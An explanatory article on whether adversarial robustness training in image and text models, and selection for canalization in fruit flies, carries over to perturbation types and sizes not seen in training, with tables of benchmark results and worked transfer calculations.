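# Does robustness training protect against unseen kinds of perturbation? Evidence from machine learning and evolution

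## What does it mean for robustness to transfer?

Robustness is a system's ability to give the same result when something disturbs it. In machine learning, the system is often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, and the result is the category. In biology, the system is a developing organism, and the result is its phenotype, any measurable trait that its genes help to produce. Engineers can make a model more robust by disturbing its inputs while it trains. Organisms can become more robust over generations if the individuals that keep their form when disturbed leave more offspring. Both processes involve particular disturbances. Robustness transfer is protection that carries over to a disturbance that was not among them.

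### Two cases

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For some of the classifiers, an attacking program added noise to every training picture, chosen to cause mistakes but limited to changing each pixel value by a small fixed amount at most. The researchers then tested these classifiers on warped pictures, in which the attacker shifts small patches as if the photograph were printed on a rubber sheet. Training on the noise prepared the classifiers poorly for this. Classifiers trained under a different limit on pixel changes did better on the warped pictures and on every other kind of attack except the noise itself.

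The second case used *Drosophila melanogaster* flies with a mutation named Bar, which shrinks the eye. These flies grow larger eyes at 18°C than at 25°C, and Waddington and Robertson (1966), in *Selection for developmental canalisation*, tried to eliminate this difference by selective breeding. In each generation they took the smallest-eyed flies from the cold batch and the largest-eyed from the warm batch and let them mate at random. After nine generations, the difference in eye size between the two temperatures had fallen from 65 facets to 55 in males and from 55 to 41 in females.

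Waddington and Robertson did not test whether these flies would also keep their form under a new stress, such as salty food. They did measure how much the flies differed from one another at a single temperature, which selection had done nothing to reduce. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, rose from 13 to 16 percent in the founders to between 16 and 20 percent nine generations later. This is weak evidence about buffering, because part of the variation is genetic, and choosing small eyes from one batch and large eyes from the other should increase genetic differences anyway.

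### Types and sizes of disturbance

A perturbation type is a family of changes to an input or an environment, such as pixel noise, image warping, heat or salinity. Perturbation size, often written ε, is the maximum size of a change of that type. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker can make, defined by a perturbation type and size. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write this set as $S$. An adversarial example is a picture $x + r$ that the model gets wrong, where $r$ is a change in $S$ that doesn't alter the true label of the original picture $x$.

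Much of the machine-learning evidence concerns three ways to limit a change in pixel values. An L-infinity attack limits the largest change to any one pixel. An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squares. An L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and three possible changes to it:

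| Change to the three pixels | L-infinity size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (+5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (+4, +4, +4) | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |

An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 4 can use the top and bottom rows. An L2 limit of 5 allows the top and middle rows, and an L1 limit of 5 allows only the middle one. So L-infinity suits an attacker who makes small changes everywhere, while L1 suits one who concentrates the change in a few places.

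The differences are enormous for real photographs. Each photograph in Kang and colleagues' experiments consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 4 has an L-infinity size of 4, an L2 size of about 1,552 and an L1 size of about 602,000, so an epsilon of 4 is meaningful only if the type of perturbation is known. None of these scales measures warping well. Sliding a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 255, which is a huge change by the L-infinity measure, though the picture looks almost the same.

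### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to be as harmful as the chosen threat model allows. In symbols, the aim is to find model settings $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ is the true label of $x$, $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is a search for the most harmful allowed change to each picture. The outer part adjusts the model to do better on the resulting pictures.

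A toy model shows how training can protect against a perturbation. The model takes three pixels with values from 0 to 1, multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 1), and adds the results. A positive total means "cat". A cat picture with pixels (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.3, so the model classifies it correctly. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to 0.1. The worst such change lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. This gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) and a score of −0.1, so the model no longer classifies the picture as a cat. A simple correction adds half of each altered pixel value to its weight, which changes the weights to (2.1, −0.75, 1). The altered picture now scores 0.045, and no other change within the limit can push the score below that.

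The training step has worked against this attack. Suppose the attacker may instead make an L1 change of 0.3, the same total as before, and subtracts all of it from the first pixel. The score drops to −0.2, and the model again fails to classify the image as a cat.

Real networks are too complicated for anyone to find the worst change exactly, so an attack program approximates it. Kang and colleagues trained on batches of 256 photographs, picking one of the 99 wrong categories at random for each picture. They also drew the perturbation size at random, between zero and a chosen maximum. For L-infinity noise, the program then changed the pixel values in ten small steps to make the network more likely to choose the wrong category, returning to the allowed set whenever a step led outside it. Kang and colleagues then updated the network using only the altered pictures.

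For testing, the researchers ran the same attack for fifty steps, because a search that stops early misses harmful changes and makes a model look safer than it is. Harmful warps were harder to find, and even with thirty steps in training and a hundred in testing, the researchers were not confident that they had found the worst ones. The measured accuracy against warping may therefore be somewhat too high.

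Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) also minimizes a worst-case loss, but takes the worst case over whole data distributions. It minimizes the highest average loss on any distribution in an uncertainty set, the set of distributions the designer wants to guard against. DRO is meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

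### Selection for constancy

The nearest biological counterpart is stabilizing selection, natural or artificial selection that favours intermediate trait values over extremes. In *Evolution of Variation and Variability Under Fluctuating, Stabilizing, and Disruptive Selection*, Pélabon, Hansen and colleagues (2010) applied it to wing shape in fruit flies for more than 20 generations. Each generation, they measured 100 males and 100 females per line. They ranked each sex by wing-shape score and bred from the 25 consecutive flies whose average was closest to the starting average. In control lines, they picked the 25 haphazardly.

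Biologists call it canalization when development evolves to be less sensitive to disturbance. Environmental canalization reduces sensitivity to conditions such as temperature, and genetic canalization reduces sensitivity to mutations and other inherited differences. In *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) suggest measuring environmental robustness as the inverse of the variance that the environment causes in a trait, and genetic robustness as the inverse of the variance that new mutations cause.

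A third source of disturbance is the random noise of development within a single body. Biologists usually estimate it from fluctuating asymmetry, the random differences between an individual's left and right sides, since both sides share the same genes and very nearly the same surroundings. De Visser and colleagues count resistance to this noise as part of environmental robustness, while Pélabon and colleagues treat it separately as developmental stability. Separating the two is more useful for studying transfer, because a fly that resists heat may still develop asymmetrically.

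Variation is the spread that a population shows. Variability, in the usage that Pélabon and colleagues adopt, is how far its members would change if their genes or surroundings did. A population can have little variation even if its members could change a lot. For example, genetically identical flies in a well-run incubator will look much alike even if two degrees of warming would change every one of them. Stabilizing selection can reduce variation without reducing variability, by weeding out gene variants that push a trait to extremes. A uniform population may also carry cryptic genetic variation, which consists of inherited differences that have little visible effect in usual conditions but show up in rare or new ones.

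So a drop in variation after selection does not prove canalization. To show canalization, an experimenter has to disturb the organisms and see how much they change. Similarly, one has to attack a classifier to learn whether it is robust, because a classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs without being robust.

### The train-by-test table

All of this evidence fits in a table where each row is what someone trained or selected on and each column is what they tested. Kang and colleagues laid out their results this way, with 32 columns for attacks of five types at several sizes. The cells where training and test match show whether the method worked, and the remaining cells show transfer. The version below has only two columns so that it can include both classifiers and flies. Its last row comes from *Selection for Canalization of the Scute Phenotype in Drosophila Melanogaster* (1960),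 in which Rendel and Sheldon selected mutant flies for low variance in the number of bristles on one part of the body.

| Trained or selected on | Tested on the same thing | Tested on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Image warps of size 4 or more (Kang and colleagues) | Accuracy on large warps generally rose | Accuracy fell against every other attack type |
| Eye size at 18°C and 25°C (Waddington and Robertson) | The gap between temperatures shrank | Spread within one temperature grew |
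| Average wing shape (Pélabon and colleagues) | Differences between flies shrank | Left-right asymmetry grew slightly |
| Constant bristle number (Rendel and Sheldon) | Bristle number settled around two | Much less sensitive to temperature than lines selected for high variance |

We can sort such results into three grades of transfer. With no transfer, training on one disturbance does not change performance against another. With partial transfer, performance against the other disturbance improves, but less than it would from training on that disturbance. With negative transfer, performance gets worse, as it did against the other attacks when Kang and colleagues trained on large warps.

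To assign a grade, one needs two more numbers besides the result itself. The untrained baseline is the performance of a system that never met either disturbance on purpose: a model trained on unaltered data, or a population bred without selection. The directly trained baseline is the performance of a system trained on the very disturbance in the test. Transfer is then a fraction:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{untrained baseline}}{\text{directly trained baseline} - \text{untrained baseline}}$$

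Suppose a noise-trained classifier gets 25 percent of warped pictures right. Whether its robustness has transferred depends on how other classifiers do on the same pictures. If an ordinary classifier gets 10 percent and a warp-trained one gets 60 percent, noise training provided 15 of the 50 points that warp training did, so the fraction is 0.3, which is partial transfer. If the ordinary classifier already gets 25 percent, nothing has transferred, and if it gets 40 percent, the noise training did harm. If the ordinary classifier gets 10 percent but the warp-trained one gets only 27 percent, noise training provided nearly all the protection that warp training did, and the score is low because warping is hard to resist.

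The bristle experiment shows why a test of transfer needs an untrained baseline. Rendel and Sheldon found that their high-variance lines were much more sensitive to temperature than either the low-variance lines or wild-type flies. Selection for constant bristle number may have protected the low-variance lines against temperature, but the same gap would appear if those lines had gained nothing and the high-variance lines had become more fragile. Comparing both sets of lines with the unselected mutant stock would distinguish these explanations. Wild-type flies cannot serve as the baseline because they lack the mutation that both sets of lines carried.

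It also matters when the baseline is measured. Waddington and Robertson compared their selected flies with the founders nine generations earlier, and with a line they had selected for greater sensitivity to temperature. Variation among flies at the same temperature rose in both selected lines. They kept no unselected line alongside these, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from selection and how much from inbreeding or small changes in the laboratory. Pélabon and colleagues ran controls in parallel, which removes much of this doubt. Inbreeding could still have contributed to their results, because parents chosen for similar wings are more likely to be related.

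Poorly chosen perturbation sizes can mislead as badly as a missing baseline. If a test uses weak noise and strong warps, training on noise will seem not to transfer to warps even if it does. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, an adversarially trained model should be almost as accurate as one trained on unattacked data. At the largest, the attack should either cut accuracy substantially even after adversarial training or alter the pictures enough to confuse people. When they deliberately chose lopsided ranges, the L1 and warping attacks looked stronger than the full results showed them to be. Testing at any single size also hid the harm done by training on large warps.

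Directly trained baselines are routine in machine learning, where a second model requires only more computing time. In selection experiments they take years, and few people have made them. Pélabon and colleagues mention one unpublished example, in which Carter and Houle selected directly on wing-shape asymmetry in one of the same fly populations. Over 42 generations, the lines selected for more asymmetry responded consistently. Of the two lines selected for less, only one responded significantly, and its response was weaker. Perhaps these flies had little protection against developmental noise left to gain. If so, the failure of stabilizing selection to provide any is weaker evidence against transfer than it appears.

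## Does adversarial training protect against attacks a model was not trained on?

Researchers have tested image classifiers on many combinations of training attack and test attack. The first large studies date from 2019, and newer measurements have mostly refined their results. Adversarial training usually gives some protection against attacks the model was not trained on, but less than training on those attacks would. Past a certain point, more training on one type of attack reduces that protection.

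### Thirty-two attacks of five types

The 2019 transfer study by Kang and colleagues covered L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise, elastic warping, and a JPEG attack. JPEG compression describes each small block of a photograph as a sum of wave patterns. A JPEG attack changes the strength of each wave by a limited amount and converts the result back into pixels. The researchers used six or seven sizes of each type, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks on every network.

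There is no set amount of warping that is equivalent to a given amount of noise, so the researchers drew only conclusions that would hold under any change of scale. One is that training on large warps can do harm. Changing the scale can't turn a fall in accuracy into a rise, so the conflict is between the types of perturbation themselves.

By the same reasoning, L2 training was a better choice than L-infinity training. Kang and colleagues paired five L-infinity training sizes, from 1 to 16, with five L2 sizes, from 300 to 4,800. In each pair, the L2-trained network did better against every kind of attack except L-infinity. Most research at the time used L-infinity noise for both training and testing, which can't reveal this difference.

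### ImageNet-UA, the earlier version

The group then built ImageNet-UA, a standard test for attacks a model was not trained on, and described it in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The paper's earlier and later versions have different attacks and scores. For the earlier version, the researchers trained 48 networks and ran eight attacks on them, using every tenth ImageNet category, 100 in all.

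Five of the eight attacks were the types from the transfer study. The other three covered the picture with fog, snow or Gabor noise, a kind of striped texture, and the attacking program adjusted each pattern to cause mistakes. For snow, it adjusted the brightness and direction of the flakes. Light snow adjusted this way fooled classifiers more effectively than heavy random snow.

The score for a single attack is Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR. It compares a network with specialists trained on that very attack, at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$:

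$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)$ is the accuracy of network $M$ under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon_k$. $\mathrm{ATA}$, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that any network trained on attack $A$ reached at that size. The networks all had the same design, but the attack size used in training could differ from the size used in the test. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a post announcing the method, explained that a score near 100 means a network does about as well as one whose designers knew the attack in advance.

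Here is a calculation for elastic warping. The specialists' accuracies are from Kang and colleagues, and the second network is invented:

| Warp size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist, percent correct | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Invented network, percent correct | 80 | 70 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 3 |

The top row adds up to 402.3 and the bottom row to 258, so the UAR is 100 × 258 / 402.3, or about 64. The invented network would look 93 percent as good as a specialist if tested only at size 0.25, but 13 percent as good if tested only at size 16. Real networks' results also depend on the sizes tested. One L2-trained network seemed to resist warping well at small sizes but did poorly on larger warps.

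The choice of six sizes still matters. The researchers set the smallest and largest by testing adversarially trained networks, much as in the transfer study. They then chose sizes in between that made each attack about as hard for networks trained against it as L-infinity noise was for networks trained against L-infinity noise. Calibrating against undefended networks would not work as well because, as OpenAI pointed out, an attack that is allowed large changes makes them in full only against a strong defence, so pictures made to fool a weak network may look barely altered.

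The main score is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. It excludes L-infinity and L2 attacks so that designers can train on them.

### How much protection carried over

Kang and colleagues reported these scores in the earlier version:

| Training | Percent correct on unaltered pictures | L-infinity UAR | L2 UAR | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
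| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

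L-infinity training at size 4 raised the network's mean score from 14.0 to 42.3 on attacks it was not trained on. That is a lot of transfer, given how little snow or warping resembles pixel noise. But for each attack, the best network trained specifically against it scored above 80, and often above 90.

UAR does not subtract the score of a network without adversarial training, so the fraction of protection that transfers is lower than the raw score suggests. Such a network scores 14.0, and training directly on the attack scores 100. On that scale, the best L2 training transfers (50.7 − 14.0) / (100 − 14.0), or about 0.43, of the possible protection. L-infinity training transfers 0.33 at size 4 and 0.21 at size 32. The score of 100 is a demanding standard because it uses the best specialist network at each attack size, rather than one network for all sizes. If the standard were 80, the best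 L2 training would transfer 0.56. With either standard, roughly half of the possible protection transfers in the best case.

More surprisingly, heavier L-infinity training reduced robustness to the held-out attacks. Between sizes 4 and 32, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean score over the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A team that measured only L-infinity robustness would have thought the network was improving. OpenAI illustrated the same pattern with L1 attacks. Training a network against L-infinity noise at first improved its robustness to both types, but heavier training then reduced its robustness to L1.

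Heavy L-infinity training must have made the network more specialized as well as less accurate overall. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 13 points between sizes 4 and 32, and a network that misclassifies clean photographs will misclassify snowy ones too. But this loss of accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on L2 noise of size 4,800 was even less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 68.3 percent, and still had a mean UAR of 50.5.

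Robustness transferred mostly in one direction, from L2 training to L-infinity attacks. The network trained on L2 attacks of size 2,400 scored 79.6 against L-infinity attacks, not far below networks trained on L-infinity attacks themselves. The network trained on L-infinity attacks of size 32 scored only 41.9 against L2 attacks. L2 training gave substantial gains against every attack except fog.

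Whether training on large warps seems to help or harm protection against L-infinity noise depends on the baseline. In this experiment, networks trained on warps of size 2, 4 and 8 had elastic UARs of 68, 81 and 91, and L-infinity UARs of 37, 36 and 31. Heavier warp training therefore gave less protection against L-infinity noise than lighter warp training, as in the transfer study, but all three networks scored far above the undefended network's 7.3. At least for this pair of perturbation types, even training on large warps was better than no adversarial training.

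Training on more types of noise did not solve the problem. Joint training on L-infinity and L2 noise took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best mean from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training could even make a network less robust. A network trained on L1 noise alone, at size 306,000, scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L-infinity. Adding L-infinity noise of size 8 to the training lowered those scores to 62 and 44, so the network became worse at resisting the type of attack that was added. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflicts between types are unavoidable for a simple kind of data, but that doesn't explain why the score against the added attack also fell. Difficulty in training may be part of the reason.

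### Protection without an attacker

Some networks gained protection without adversarial training. The AugMix training method blends several randomly altered copies of each picture, without searching for harmful changes or adding random noise. It raised a standard network's mean UAR from 13.2 to 23.2 in the earlier version of ImageNet-UA. The baseline differs slightly from 14.0 because these networks had learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

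AugMix gained 10 points, compared with nearly 37 for the best L2 training. Robustness training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, but AugMix raised it from 94.2 to 95.1 percent. Scores rose from 24.9 to 38.8 against warping and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but stayed at 1.8 against the JPEG attack.

Increasing the training data roughly a thousandfold added about half as much protection as AugMix. Kang and colleagues tested a larger network that had also trained on about a billion additional images. Its mean UAR was 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design without the extra images, and its L-infinity score rose only from 2.5 to 3.0.

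### ImageNet-UA, the later version

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with a larger set of attacks. The new version is still dated 2019 but covers networks from as late as 2023. It has 19 attacks outside the L-infinity, L2 and L1 families, and eight of them form the core test. JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor remain in the core. The four new core attacks overlay wood-like rings, overlay coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), shift colours within horizontal bars ("glitch"), or reduce parts of the picture to coarse blocks ("pixel").

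The researchers also replaced UAR with a simpler score called UA2, the average accuracy over the eight core attacks, each at one medium size. Unlike UAR, UA2 includes no comparison with models trained directly against each attack, so it can show that protection carried over but not what fraction did. A UA2 of 14 is therefore not comparable to a mean UAR of 14. The attacks leave the pictures recognizable. In one study, human raters correctly labelled 91.2 percent of attacked pictures, compared with 95.4 percent of clean ones.

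On the full 1,000-category ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues found the following for one network design, in percent correct:

| Training | Unaltered | UA2 | JPEG | Wood | Snow | Glitch | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity, size 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| L2, size 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 0.3 |

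Size 8/255 is the same as size 8 in the earlier version, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. Neither kind of training helps much against kaleidoscope patterns. L2 training again has the higher average accuracy, but only because of the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages about 10.2 percent and the L-infinity-trained one about 10.4 percent. An average over attacks can therefore depend heavily on which attacks are included.

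Transfer improved here as the L-infinity perturbations used in training got larger. UA2 rose from 6.4 at size 2/255 to 7.9 at 4/255 and 10.0 at 8/255. This fits with the earlier version, where the mean score was flat between sizes 4 and 8 and fell only at larger sizes.

The later version also contains a test in which adversarially trained networks did worse than an ordinary one. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the core attacks at random, without searching for harmful settings, the ordinary network got 55.2 percent of pictures right, the L2-trained network 43.2 percent and the L-infinity-trained network 40.6 percent. The trained networks did worse because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ordinary network kept 73 percent of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, the L2-trained network 77 percent and the L-infinity-trained network 74 percent. Still,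 the ordinary network would have been the better choice for a user who faces bad weather rather than an attacker.

AugMix looks weaker on this test, raising UA2 only from 1.6 to 3.5. DINOv2 scored highest, at 27.7. It is a much larger network, pretrained on a large scale on unlabelled pictures, with no adversarial training. The researchers' standard L-infinity attack left DINOv2 with 15.3 percent accuracy, but a stronger search called AutoAttack reduced that to zero, so a stronger search might lower its UA2 as well.

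### Twelve attacks in 2025

The 2019 results came from a few network designs and one group's attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, provide a newer measurement on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They tested networks against 12 attacks, including the eight core attacks from the later ImageNet-UA. Without the extra training terms that they were studying, the results in percent correct included these:

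| Attack | Trained on L2, size 0.5 | Trained on L-infinity, size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| L-infinity | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Elastic warping | 45.1 | 51.0 |
| Recolouring | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| StAdv, another warping attack | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| All 12, worst case for each picture | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Judging how much of this is transfer requires a network without adversarial training, tested on the same attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy averaged 7.4 percent on the eight core attacks. The two networks here average about 50 and 51 percent on those attacks at the same medium sizes. The figures come from different papers and separately trained networks, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

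The bottom row counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands all 12 attacks on it, so it is a better guide for anyone who expects a determined attacker. The L2-trained network averages 44 percent accuracy over the 12 attacks, but an attacker who can choose among them defeats it on 99.9 percent of pictures. StAdv alone defeats it on nearly as many.

The elastic attack is adapted from StAdv, and both move pixels around, but they smooth and limit the movement differently. The L2-trained network classified 45 percent of images correctly against one and less than 1 percent against the other. A test with a single warping attack therefore can't show that a network is robust to warping in general.

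L2 training is also no longer ahead in these results. Over the ten attacks that neither network trained on, the L-infinity network averages 47 percent and the L2 network 43, probably because the L-infinity training allowed larger changes to the pictures. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in the L2 training. The 2019 advice to prefer L2 holds for networks trained at suitable perturbation sizes on ImageNet pictures, but not for every size and dataset.

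Dai and colleagues also showed that a network can easily lose its protection against older attacks when it is trained only on the newest one. They continued training an L2-trained network on StAdv only. Accuracy against StAdv rose from 2 to 54.5 percent, while accuracy against L2 attacks dropped from 69.7 to 45.5 percent. They then continued with L-infinity noise only, and accuracy against StAdv fell back to 11 percent. Some remedies exist, such as penalizing the network when an attack changes its outputs a lot.

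### Leaderboards that test one type at one size

RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers, has usually tested each one against a single kind of noise at a fixed size. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, tested ten RobustBench models against several kinds. Their accuracy was on average 12.3 percentage points lower across these kinds than against L-infinity noise alone, and 23.5 points lower against the worst kind for each model. L-infinity-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The exact gaps depend on the sizes of L1 and L2 noise in the test, for the same reason that warps and noise were hard to compare in 2019.

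In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest change to each picture that would cause a mistake, instead of choosing one attack size. A picture survives an attack of size ε if its smallest harmful change is larger than ε, so the smallest changes for all the pictures give the accuracy at any size. Because the search can miss the true minimum, they combined many attack programs and kept the smallest change that any of them found.

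Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, at different attack sizes. Changing the size changed the ranking of nearly all of them. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. Under L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. For example, a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity noise together and a model trained only on L-infinity noise swapped places under L2 attack once the size exceeded the usual test value. These results confirm, with much stronger models, the 2019 warning about testing at a single size. The warning applies equally to conclusions about which training transfers better.

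### From one size to another

Until now, "transfer" has mostly meant transfer between types. In September 2026, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, examined transfer between sizes of a single type. They trained separate networks on L-infinity noise of one fixed size each and tested every network at every size. These are their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent correct:

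| Trained at | Unaltered | Test 1/255 | Test 2/255 | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

In almost every column, the network trained at the matching size does best. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one size generalizes poorly to others. This is clearest when the attack is larger than those used in training. The network trained at 1/255 falls from 86.8 percent at its own size to 20.5 percent at 8/255, where training at that size gives 43.1 percent. The transfer fraction is 0.48, compared with 0.25 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and 0.20 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

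Training against large attacks protects against smaller ones better than "poorly" suggests. The network trained at 8/255 gets 80.3 percent right at 1/255, only 6.5 points below the network trained at 1/255 and well above the 57.9 percent of a network without adversarial training. Its main loss is in accuracy on unaltered pictures, where it trails the ordinary network by 11 points. Every change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so training at 8/255 covers the small attacks even though it doesn't concentrate on them.

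Drawing the attack size at random during training, as Kang and colleagues did in 2019, reduces the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack. In Hou and Liu's version, accuracy was 87.6 percent on unaltered pictures and 39.2 percent against attacks of size 8/255. Training only at 8/255 gave lower accuracy on unaltered pictures but higher accuracy against those attacks. Hou and Liu also designed a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input, which the user has to supply.

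They found a milder conflict in text. They trained a news classifier against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, and varied how different the replacements could be. Training at the loosest limit, 0.9, raised accuracy at that limit from 7.9 to 23.3 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by only about one point. Training at a limit of 0.1 gave no protection at 0.9, where accuracy was 7.0 percent.

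### Edits and insertions in text

Attacks on language models also come in different types, and the evidence about them is newer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts. These include retrievers, which find passages for a search query, rerankers, which put the passages in order, and reward models, which grade answers during chatbot training. Scores make it easy to define when an attack succeeds. An editing attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place or a rejected answer above the preferred one, and an insertion attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence raises the score of the surrounding text.

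The researchers trained models on one kind of attack at a time and then ran the others. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. HotFlip uses the model's own gradients, which measure how its score responds to small changes, to pick the most damaging word replacements. For edits, the measure of robustness is how many the attacker needs, with failed attacks counting as 512. The rerankers gave these results at medium training strength:

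| Training | Simple edits needed | HotFlip edits needed | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |

Protection carries over between the two kinds of editing, with transfer fractions of about 0.4 from simple edits to HotFlip and 0.5 in the other direction. It does not carry over between editing and inserting sentences. Training on either one left the reranker slightly easier to fool with the other, though these losses are small enough that "no transfer" may describe them better than "negative transfer".

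Transfer between types of attack varies by model. In the reward models that Tamber and colleagues tested, training on inserted sentences raised the number of HotFlip edits needed from 94 to 142, compared with 258 for direct training on HotFlip, a transfer fraction of 0.29. In the rerankers, training on one of these types of attack gave no protection against the other.

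## Why does robustness to one kind of attack not carry over to others?

A network's robustness to every change in a set A guarantees robustness to every change in a set B only if A contains B. The usual types of attack overlap so little that this guarantee is almost useless. Any further protection depends on which image features the network relies on, and a feature that resists one attack may be easy to alter with another.

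### What a guarantee covers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) attacked networks on such photographs with perturbations of size 4/255 (about 0.0157) for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. Later work has reused these sizes.

Suppose someone proves that no L-infinity change of up to 4/255 (about 0.0157) can alter a network's answer. An L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value, so the proof is guaranteed to cover L2 changes only up to a length of 0.0157. That is less than one percent of the length that Singh and colleagues allowed.

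An L2 proof covers more in the other direction, but it still doesn't cover every attack that changes each number by up to 4/255. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is about three times the L2 limit of 2. To stay within that limit, an attacker who changes every number equally can change each by only 2/√150,528, or about 1.3/255.

The same arithmetic gives the other pairs. Each entry is the largest size that the proof covers, as a share of the size used in testing:

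| Proof for | L-infinity attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 100% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| L2, 2 | 33% | 100% | 2.7% |
| L1, 75 | 3.2% | 9.7% | 100% |

These figures ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. With that rule, the L2 proof covers L1 changes up to 4 instead of 2, and the other entries stay the same. The problem is worse for larger pictures, because the ratio between L-infinity and L2 sizes grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also notes that in high dimensions, a change with a small L-infinity size can move a picture very far from the original in L2 distance.

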